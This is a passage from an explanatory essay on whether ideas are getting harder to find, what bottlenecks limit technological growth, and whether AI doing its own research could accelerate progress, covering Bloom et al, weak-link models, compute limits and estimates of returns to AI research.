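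Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones) proposed another explanation in 2009, the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and the amount to learn keeps growing. Researchers can respond by studying longer or by specialising in a narrower field, but if they specialise, they need colleagues who know the rest.

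Patent records fit this account. Inventors were older at their first patent than in earlier decades, and research teams had grown. Inventors also moved between technical fields less often, as one would expect if each field took longer to learn. According to the essay on stagnation, specialisation also makes it harder to connect distant fields, because nobody knows both. None of these trends proves that accumulated knowledge is the cause, since teams might also have grown because of expensive equipment or changes in how universities give credit.

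The two explanations have different implications for AI. Any researcher, human or machine, would have to beat the higher standard. The burden of knowledge arises largely because every person starts out knowing nothing and has a limited career, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it.

### Does the result depend on what counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that Bloom et al's case studies never examine any ideas. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chip makers were adding transistors over a million times faster with 18 times as many researchers.

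Guzey and colleagues also object that the study's definition changes from case to case. Life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage, so for medicine the study counts years of life saved. Crop yields also rose in roughly straight lines, but the study measures their growth in percentages. Guzey and colleagues think that choosing the measure to fit the historical trend makes the conclusion nearly automatic, because if output is steady by construction, research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Using a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to each extra year of life, they calculate that medical research became 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006.

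Guzey and colleagues are right about the word "ideas", and Bloom and colleagues concede in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But the two results for chips don't conflict. With β at 0.2, absolute output per researcher grows as A^0.8, so a million-fold rise in density (A) makes it about 63,000 times larger, close to what Guzey and colleagues find. Each researcher came to add far more transistors, but they amounted to a far smaller percentage increase. The relevant question for a pause is what happens to a trend when research effort stops growing, and keeping Moore's law on schedule took 18 times as many researchers, however an idea is defined.

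Another of their objections is harder to answer. An economist in an earlier century might have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and found steeply diminishing returns, without learning anything about the transistor that would replace them. Nicholas Bloom himself told an interviewer that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. That can't be determined from the case studies, and although it might be from the national figures, those rest on total factor productivity, which changes for many reasons besides research.

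### Less able researchers, or less growth per idea?

One such reason is that the average ability of researchers may have fallen. The share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that average ability among US researchers fell 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

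Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from earnings, because nobody tested it directly. They compare people who move between research and other work with people who stay, assuming that those who move are close to the borderline between the two. Graduates who left research earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that the borderline researcher is less able than the average one. The spread of researchers' earnings has also widened since 1960, as it would if the field had taken in people of more varied ability. The estimate assumes that pay reflects ability, and it relies on a model to extend the pattern to years before the job-change data begin.

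A decline of this kind ends once the share of people in research stops rising. Earlier studies treated the whole fall in research productivity as permanent, and so, in Ekerdt and Wu's view, they predicted too little growth. With the correction, predicted long-run growth is 1.85 times higher, which in one standard model adds half a percentage point a year. Long-run growth is inversely proportional to β, so this is the same as cutting β nearly in half. Ideas still get harder to find, but less steeply. (The correction also shows a way in which AI researchers could differ from human ones, because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first.)

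Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, built a 45-year record of patenting by every firm in the United States. They used it to examine separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. Patents per unit of research have risen. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and that relationship has stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patenting doesn't explain has declined.

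If patents are a fair measure of ideas, research is working as well as it ever did and something else is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains what this would mean for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth requires more researchers, and AI could supply them in great numbers. But if the obstacle comes after an idea is found, even a very large supply of artificial researchers would help the economy less than people hope.

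Patents are a doubtful measure, though. A company can file more of them without inventing more, and Bui mentions that established firms may use research to build patent thickets that keep competitors out. That would raise the number of patents per researcher without increasing growth. It also can't explain the chip results, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself.

Still, both studies give reasons to distrust 3.4 as a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The figure probably partly reflects a decline in average ability, and it may also reflect market obstacles unrelated to discovery. Sceptics who expect AI research to stall because the national β is so high are therefore relying on a number that combines several causes, most of which don't affect an AI company's search for better algorithms.

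### The dispute over disruptive science

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive over several decades. Many people took this as further evidence that science is running down. The study used an index of whether later work cites a paper *instead of* the work it built on, or together with it:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

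F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2 scores 0.4. A discovery that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, because later papers rarely cite them.

A paper with no references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because B and R are then zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the original data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts of the index's distribution, but the averages still included them. Most had no recorded references in the databases that Holst and colleagues could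 check. When they examined 100 papers and 100 patents without recorded references, they found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work, which the databases had failed to record.

Such gaps were more common for older work. As record-keeping improved, false perfect scores became rarer and the average score fell. Excluding the false scores almost eliminates the decline for papers and substantially reduces it for patents.

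Holst and colleagues also examined the two robustness checks that Park and colleagues had pointed to. One check shuffled citations at random to see how much of the decline the network's structure would produce by itself. The shuffled network showed almost the same decline as the real one, because shuffling leaves papers without references unchanged. The other check was a regression that adjusted for the number of references but did not account for the jump at zero references. After Holst and colleagues added a term for papers with no references, the regression explained 95% of the variation for papers, up from 15%.

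The reanalysis seems convincing for papers, but it doesn't explain all of the decline in patents. Even a confirmed decline would be weak evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, because the index doesn't measure effort. A field can advance quickly by building on earlier work, as chip making did for decades.

### Harder to find is not the same as running out

Diminishing returns mean that each further improvement takes more research. A field that had run out of improvements would stop advancing however much research it did, and none of the declines that Bloom and colleagues measured looks like that. Transistor density, for example, kept doubling on schedule for as long as chip makers kept adding researchers.

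A limited supply of materials and physical effects doesn't mean that ideas must run out, because old ideas can be combined into new ones. Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory of recombinant growth compares this process to plant breeding, where new varieties come from crossing old ones. A hundred ideas can be paired in 4,950 ways and two hundred in 19,900, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs to try. Each successful combination joins the stock and can be combined again. In Weitzman's model, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds anyone's capacity to test them, and growth then depends on how much society spends on developing promising ones.

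The number of combinations grows much faster when they can include more than two ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. For N = 100, that is about 10^30. If a billion laboratories had each tested one recipe a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 0.03% of them.

A large supply of recipes doesn't guarantee that researchers will keep finding good ones, a problem Charles Jones took up in a later paper on recipes and growth. Suppose that recipe quality is random and follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are extremely rare. The best of K recipes then has a quality of roughly ln K. If researchers test a fixed number of recipes each year, K grows steadily but ln K grows more and more slowly, and so does technology. If instead they can search all the combinations of N ingredients, K is 2^N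 and the best quality is about 0.69 × N. Each new ingredient then adds as much as the last, and if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does technology.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the search keeps up with the number of combinations. It also assumes that quality has no upper limit, which is false for some technologies, such as heat engines. Progress therefore doesn't have to end just because the number of elements is finite, but a physical limit can end it for a particular technology. Someone who thinks that AI will stop short of dangerous abilities needs an argument for such a limit, and the rising cost of research isn't one.

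### What happens when effort stops growing

According to *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, ideas have become harder to find while researchers have become more numerous and better equipped, and the rate of progress depends on the balance between the two. For most of the past century in the United States, research effort has grown enough to keep technology advancing. If effort stops growing, whether because a government limits it or because there are fewer young people to hire, technological progress slows.

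The production function gives a rough idea of how much. If effort stays fixed, and λ is 1, the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Suppose that chip makers had frozen their research at its 1971 level. Growth in transistor density would have fallen from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and density would have doubled about ten times instead of 21.

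A freeze on effort slows progress gradually. Under a steady trend, β · g₀ equals the growth rate of effort before the freeze, so the rate of progress halves after a time equal to one divided by that growth rate. In chips, where effort grew about 7% a year, this takes 15 years. In a field where effort had been doubling every year, it takes about 17 months. AI companies have been expanding their training compute even faster than that, so just holding their research inputs at today's level could slow their progress noticeably within a year or two, as long as the limit covers every input that matters. A limit on the number of human researchers would do much less if AI models could replace them.

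## What besides ideas limits how fast technology can advance?

A new idea changes little until someone tests it, builds it and persuades people to use it, and better thinking can't make all of those steps instant. A bottleneck is an input or task that people can't easily replace, so it limits the pace of the whole process. Charles Jones points out that people now have desktop computers about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which quotes him, adds that the US economy kept growing at its usual rate of about 2% a year.

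### Cost disease and weak links

Imagine a clinic where each visit takes an hour of paperwork and an hour of examination, and any member of staff can do either. If software halves the paperwork, a visit takes an hour and a half of work, and the clinic can see 33% more patients. Halving the paperwork again adds 20%, and a third halving adds 11%. Even with instant paperwork, a visit still takes an hour, so the clinic sees twice as many patients as at the start and can do no better, however fast the software becomes. (If the clerks can't examine patients, it sees no more patients at all.)

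Examinations began as half of the clinic's payroll and ended as all of it. William Baumol described this pattern, which economists call the cost disease, for whole economies in 1967. As industries that improve quickly, such as farming, make their products cheap, a growing share of spending goes to industries that improve slowly, including many services. Overall growth then slows towards the pace of those industries.

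The clinic's tasks are strict complements, so more of one can't make up for less of another. Automating a share s of such tasks at infinite speed multiplies output by 1/(1−s). Output doubles if half of the tasks are automated, and rises 10-fold at 90% and 100-fold at 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build a "weak link" growth model from similar but less rigid tasks. They find that the economy can grow at a steady exponential rate if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Workers do a vanishing share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive. This may be why growth has not exploded despite two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip.

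Economists measure how easily one task's output can replace another's with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is 0 for strict complements. As long as it is below 1, an unlimited amount of one task yields only a limited amount of output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the limit. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

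(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, by 50% at 0.5, and by 238% at 0.75.

These figures are low because they assume that nothing else changes. Work worth a third of GDP accounts for about half of all wages, and the people who did it would look for other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it equally well, the same model with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48% instead of 18%. That is still a one-off gain, and smaller than 20 years of growth at 2% would bring.

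### Why slow growth is not a sign of safety

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. However, the estimate relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which leaves little of the result.

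Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of US business, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations set β at 3, the value for the whole economy, which probably overstates how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

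In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views of weak links. History can't settle this dispute, because people have never automated nearly everything. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not people can eventually automate every task, so a government that waited for GDP figures to show explosive growth coming would get very little warning.

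GDP is also a poor guide to what AI can do in a particular field. Coey (2025) notes that overall growth can be slow even while broad sectors change radically. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Producing something requires every link to hold, whereas an attacker has to break only one. Someone could use a model that is superhuman at software engineering but mediocre at everything else to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Weak links are a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, but not to think that dangerous abilities are far away.

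### Experiments, trials and construction

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, considers what would hold back "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age no faster for a brilliant scientist, and each experiment may have to wait for the result of the last.
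- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws can't be broken at all.

Amodei guesses that such models could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks a tenfold speed-up is more likely than a hundredfold one because some experiments have to happen one after another. If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for cells and patients, infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster.

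Tenfold is still a lot, and Amodei defends the figure by arguing that much of the delay in biology comes from missing insight. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he lists can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei himself expects intelligence to provide ways around many of them over time.

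Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models similar limits on research. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. With fairly strong bottlenecks (equivalent to a σ of 0.5), making all these inputs infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25. If AI makes up just half of these inputs, and the rest are microscopes, buildings and materials, making AI infinitely productive would multiply the rate by 1.44.

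The results change greatly when AI also takes over the researchers' own work. An infinitely capable AI that did a quarter of their tasks would speed up progress at most fourfold, but one that did 90% could speed it up 225-fold. These numbers follow from an assumed σ and are not forecasts. Jones expects much bigger gains in mathematics and software, where nearly every task is cognitive, than in drug development, where experiments take up much of the time. AI may therefore bring rapid progress in software years before it transforms medicine.

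Developers of AI have to wait too. A chip factory takes years to build, and training a frontier model takes months. Developers have little reason to train a model for several years, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a shorter run started later would produce a better model by the same date. If the effective computing power available at the start of a run grows by a factor of k a year, the best model for a given deadline comes from a run lasting 1/ln k years. At k = 3, that is about 11 months. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that training runs longer than about 15 months wouldn't be worthwhile. These waits limit how quickly each generation of models can be developed, but much less than trials in patients limit drug research.

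### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the most important delays come after a technology leaves the laboratory. O'Reilly summarises their essay "AI as Normal Technology" as arguing that the pace of adoption determines how fast technology changes, and that economic, social and infrastructure factors slow adoption. In his slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

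Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides technological progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organisations change their procedures, rules and habits to suit them. Later stages depend on earlier ones, but researchers also learn from users' experience. If researchers need that experience, slow adoption slows research too. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, a company instead develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

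Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. Automating the reading of scans has not made the rest of a radiologist's job unnecessary.

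Adoption can be fast, though. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these people used it only a little, and the survey supports this, since AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that safety-critical fields adopt technology slowly, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

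Hospitals, courts and factories will probably take a long time to reorganise around AI. But a pause concerns what frontier models can do, and a model has those abilities as soon as a company has trained it. Hackers and the company's own researchers can use it without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow adoption restrains frontier development mainly through money, because companies that earn little from their models can't keep paying for larger ones.

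### Chips, electricity, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest constraint. The supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10^29 calculations, and the supply of data about 2 × 10^30, but the data estimate was extremely uncertain because it depended on how much images, video and AI-written text could add to human writing.

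In later work, Epoch AI did not find a physical limit that would be reached sooner. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. Supplying that power requires a lot of construction, but companies can build their own gas plants or split a run between sites.

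Money may limit AI training sooner than electricity does. If training compute keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, as it has in the past, and chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year, spending on the largest run has to more than triple every year. A developer that spends $1 billion on a run today would need over $100 billion in four years, and more than the entire annual output of the United States in nine. Growth in training compute therefore has to slow within a decade, unless AI makes the economy vastly larger by then.

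If spending stopped rising and only the chips improved, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. In the idea production function, with compute as the only input, progress would eventually slow to between a fifth and a quarter of its former pace. This large slowdown would happen without a government order, but only after several more years of very fast growth. AI that does research could weaken the slowdown by supplying effort in other ways.

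Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, partly because of limits on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) he argues that recent gains relied on expanding this training from a very small base. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can multiply it by 100 and only double the total bill, but the next hundredfold increase costs about 50 times the new total. Ord also argues that the method is inefficient, because a model may work for hours and receive only a single verdict of success or failure. A company can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question, but then it pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

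Ord argues persuasively that an easy source of growth is ending, but he is less persuasive about when progress will slow, which depends on whether researchers find another source. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were still rising at about their usual rate in September 2026. Ord's view is compatible with Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI estimated how much compute companies could use, while Ord questions how much they will gain from it.

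### Ceilings set by physics

Amodei mentions one ceiling that applies to computing itself. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A recent AI chip uses somewhat less than 10^−12 joules for each calculation. If a calculation erases 1,000 bits, it needs at least about 3 × 10^−18 joules, so energy efficiency could improve by a factor of roughly 250,000, or 18 doublings. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, chips would reach the bound after 45 years.

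Present chip designs will hit a limit sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that these designs could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which would take 19 years at the same pace. Even then, companies could keep adding chips and power plants. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible with a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses.

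Limits on the whole economy are further away. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, people would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years. They would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,350 years, and that of every star in the Milky Way after about 2,500. Energy use doesn't have to grow with the economy, and Corbet (2025) notes in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, showed in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that output can't keep growing forever either. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has roughly 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies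 as large as today's.

Corbet argues for a nearer plateau, partly because astronomers have found no trace of civilisations that harness the energy of whole stars. He cites the reported decline in disruptive papers as one sign that technology is already slowing, but Holst and colleagues traced that decline mostly to missing records. He allows that the plateau may still lie far beyond present technology.

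Faster growth would reach these ceilings sooner. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* includes a warning that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much GDP with the kinds of inputs it uses now. At 3% growth a year, the economy would reach that size in 115 years, but at 30% it would take 13. Energy use growing at 30% a year would take about 35 years to match the energy Earth receives from sunlight. Growth that fast could therefore run into physical limits within a lifetime, but only after AI had transformed the economy.

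## Can AI that does research escape these limits?

AI could restore the old loop in which better technology supported more people, who found more ideas. A company that makes its models more efficient can run more copies on the same chips and use the extra copies to research further improvements. Ideas would still get harder to find, so progress would speed up only if the number of AIs doing research grew fast enough to compensate.

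### When progress speeds itself up

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can now run two such researchers. The next doubling takes four papers, but two researchers can write those in two months, so progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If the next doubling takes eight papers instead, they need four months, and progress slows. Davidson calls the first outcome "Foom" and the second "Fizzle". Which one happens depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

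The idea production function leads to the same condition. Let A be the level of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so research effort R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in g = R^λ · A^(−β) gives

g = A^(λ−β)

up to a constant. Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows but never stops.

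Take β = 0.5. If r is 1.2, λ is 0.6, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 0.93 of the time. If r is 0.7, λ is 0.35, and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take 3.7 years at r = 1.2, compared with 5 years at r = 1 and a little over 8 years at r = 0.7. (The value of r alone doesn't determine how sharply the pace changes. Davidson's eight-paper case also has an r of about 0.7, but with λ at 1 and β at 1.4, each doubling takes a third longer.)

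At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. That can't happen, because several of the assumptions behind it would fail along the way. It assumes that AI does all of the research, since any tasks left to people would become a bottleneck. It also assumes that experiments and training runs speed up as much as the researchers do, and that r stays above 1. But r can't stay above 1 forever, because every task needs some computation, which limits how efficient software can become. Nobody knows how far current software is from that limit.

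An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but progress could still be dangerously fast for a year. Davidson estimates, for illustration, that the chips used to train an AI able to replace human researchers could run it 40 million times a second, with each run producing one small piece of output. Even if it took a thousand runs to match one second of human work, that would equal 40,000 people working without a break, while the leading companies had only hundreds of researchers. He thinks software progress might become ten times faster. If it did, a doubling that used to take eight months would take 0.8 months. Even if r were only 0.7, the pace would fall by half only after software had improved a hundredfold, which would take about seven months.

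### Estimates of r

On a steady trend, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chips have an r of about 5, but chip progress never became runaway growth, because chips don't do the research that produces better chips. The relevant evidence for AI comes from software.

Davidson described early work by Epoch AI on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency between 2014 and 2016 took slightly less than twice the effort of the doubling between 2012 and 2014, which puts r just above 1. He called the data very noisy.

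Several later studies used longer records. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared the doubling times of different kinds of software with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI studied computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for language models and vision. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects these estimates and adds his own.

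| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

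Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The result also depends heavily on what counts as research effort. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold, r is about 1.25. If research effort is instead measured by compute for experiments, and that compute grows 4.5-fold a year as training compute has, the same progress implies an r of only 0.73. A government therefore can't determine from these figures whether AI research would accelerate by itself, but it also can't rule that out just because research productivity is falling.

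### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, covers technology in general. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. They start from the claim that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast, roughly twentyfold a year or more.

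The estimated growth of AI labour combines several trends. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic progress makes each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and tool use, add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. Together, these trends improve the best models as if their training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Companies also acquire more chips to run the models. AI labour is still a small part of the world's research effort, so its growth has little effect on the total. Once AI labour matches human labour, the total grows almost as fast as AI labour does.

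The idea production function shows how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. To make the same progress ten times faster, effort would have to rise 50-fold within ten years and, if λ is 1, also be ten times higher at every step. By the end of the decade it would be about 500 times today's level, or about 5,000 times if λ is 0.5. If AI labour grew twentyfold a year, it would pass those levels two to three years after matching human labour. The value of β doesn't change the answer, because the ideas of the next hundred years are equally hard to find whether the search takes a century or a decade.

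The calculation is persuasive about how much thinking would be available, but less so about how much progress that thinking would produce. It treats all research effort as cognitive labour, but much research also needs patients, telescopes or factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. They also expect AI labour to keep growing at this rate after it matches human labour, although companies can't keep raising their spending on chips so quickly.

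### Why efficiency and capability both matter

Most models of AI research treat effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI progress feeds back into research through both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks).

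Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, and progress keeps accelerating by itself only if both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do, like the examinations in the clinic, limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its supply of AI labour never grows.

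Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency by pooling four measurements of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. Together they suggest a 2.5-fold improvement a year, while staff at frontier companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, the returns to capability are 3.45. With the same inputs but σ at 0, meaning that no task can substitute for another, the returns are still 1.35. These figures assume that length is what makes a task hard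 for AI, but choosing a research direction may be hard for other reasons.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. Researchers also know the least about efficiency, with estimates ranging from 9% a year to more than threefold.

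He concludes that a government wanting to slow frontier AI should target efficiency first. In his central case, cutting the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent self-sustaining acceleration, however quickly capability improved. But the 95% interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary cut could be anything from nothing to 60%. A government would also have to stop researchers from finding ways to run models more cheaply, which looks much harder than counting chips. His model also leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments.

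### Do AI researchers need more chips?

AI research is largely experimental. Testing a better training method means training models with it, which takes chips and time. If experiments and researchers are complements, a company with a million AI researchers and no extra compute would soon have most of them waiting for results.

Applying the economy's weak-link formula to research shows how much this could matter. If research labour and experiments each account for half of research spending, an unlimited supply of AI labour would only double research effort with σ at 0.5, and would raise it by 19% with σ at 0.2. After that, effort could grow no further without more chips, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find, even if r was above 1. If σ is greater than 1, labour can replace experiments and there is no such limit.

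Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. Tadepalli notes that their estimates range from perfect complements to substitutes. The result depends on how they count experiments. When they count the total compute available for research, their estimate of σ is well above 1. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies shifted heavily towards it, as we would expect if compute can replace researchers.

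In their other specification, they assume that an experiment is useful only if its size keeps up with that of the largest models. Frontier training runs have grown so quickly that such an experiment has become more expensive, despite cheaper chips. Companies didn't respond by replacing these experiments with staff, so the estimated σ is close to zero. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, and spending data can't settle it. Barnett's catalogue of innovations somewhat supports the pessimistic view, since the compute required by the more compute-intensive ones doubled each year.

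Davidson takes the need for experiments more seriously than any other objection, but he doesn't consider it decisive. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and analyse the results more carefully. Some improvements hardly need large experiments. Better prompting often requires no retraining, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) often uses less than 1% of the original training compute.

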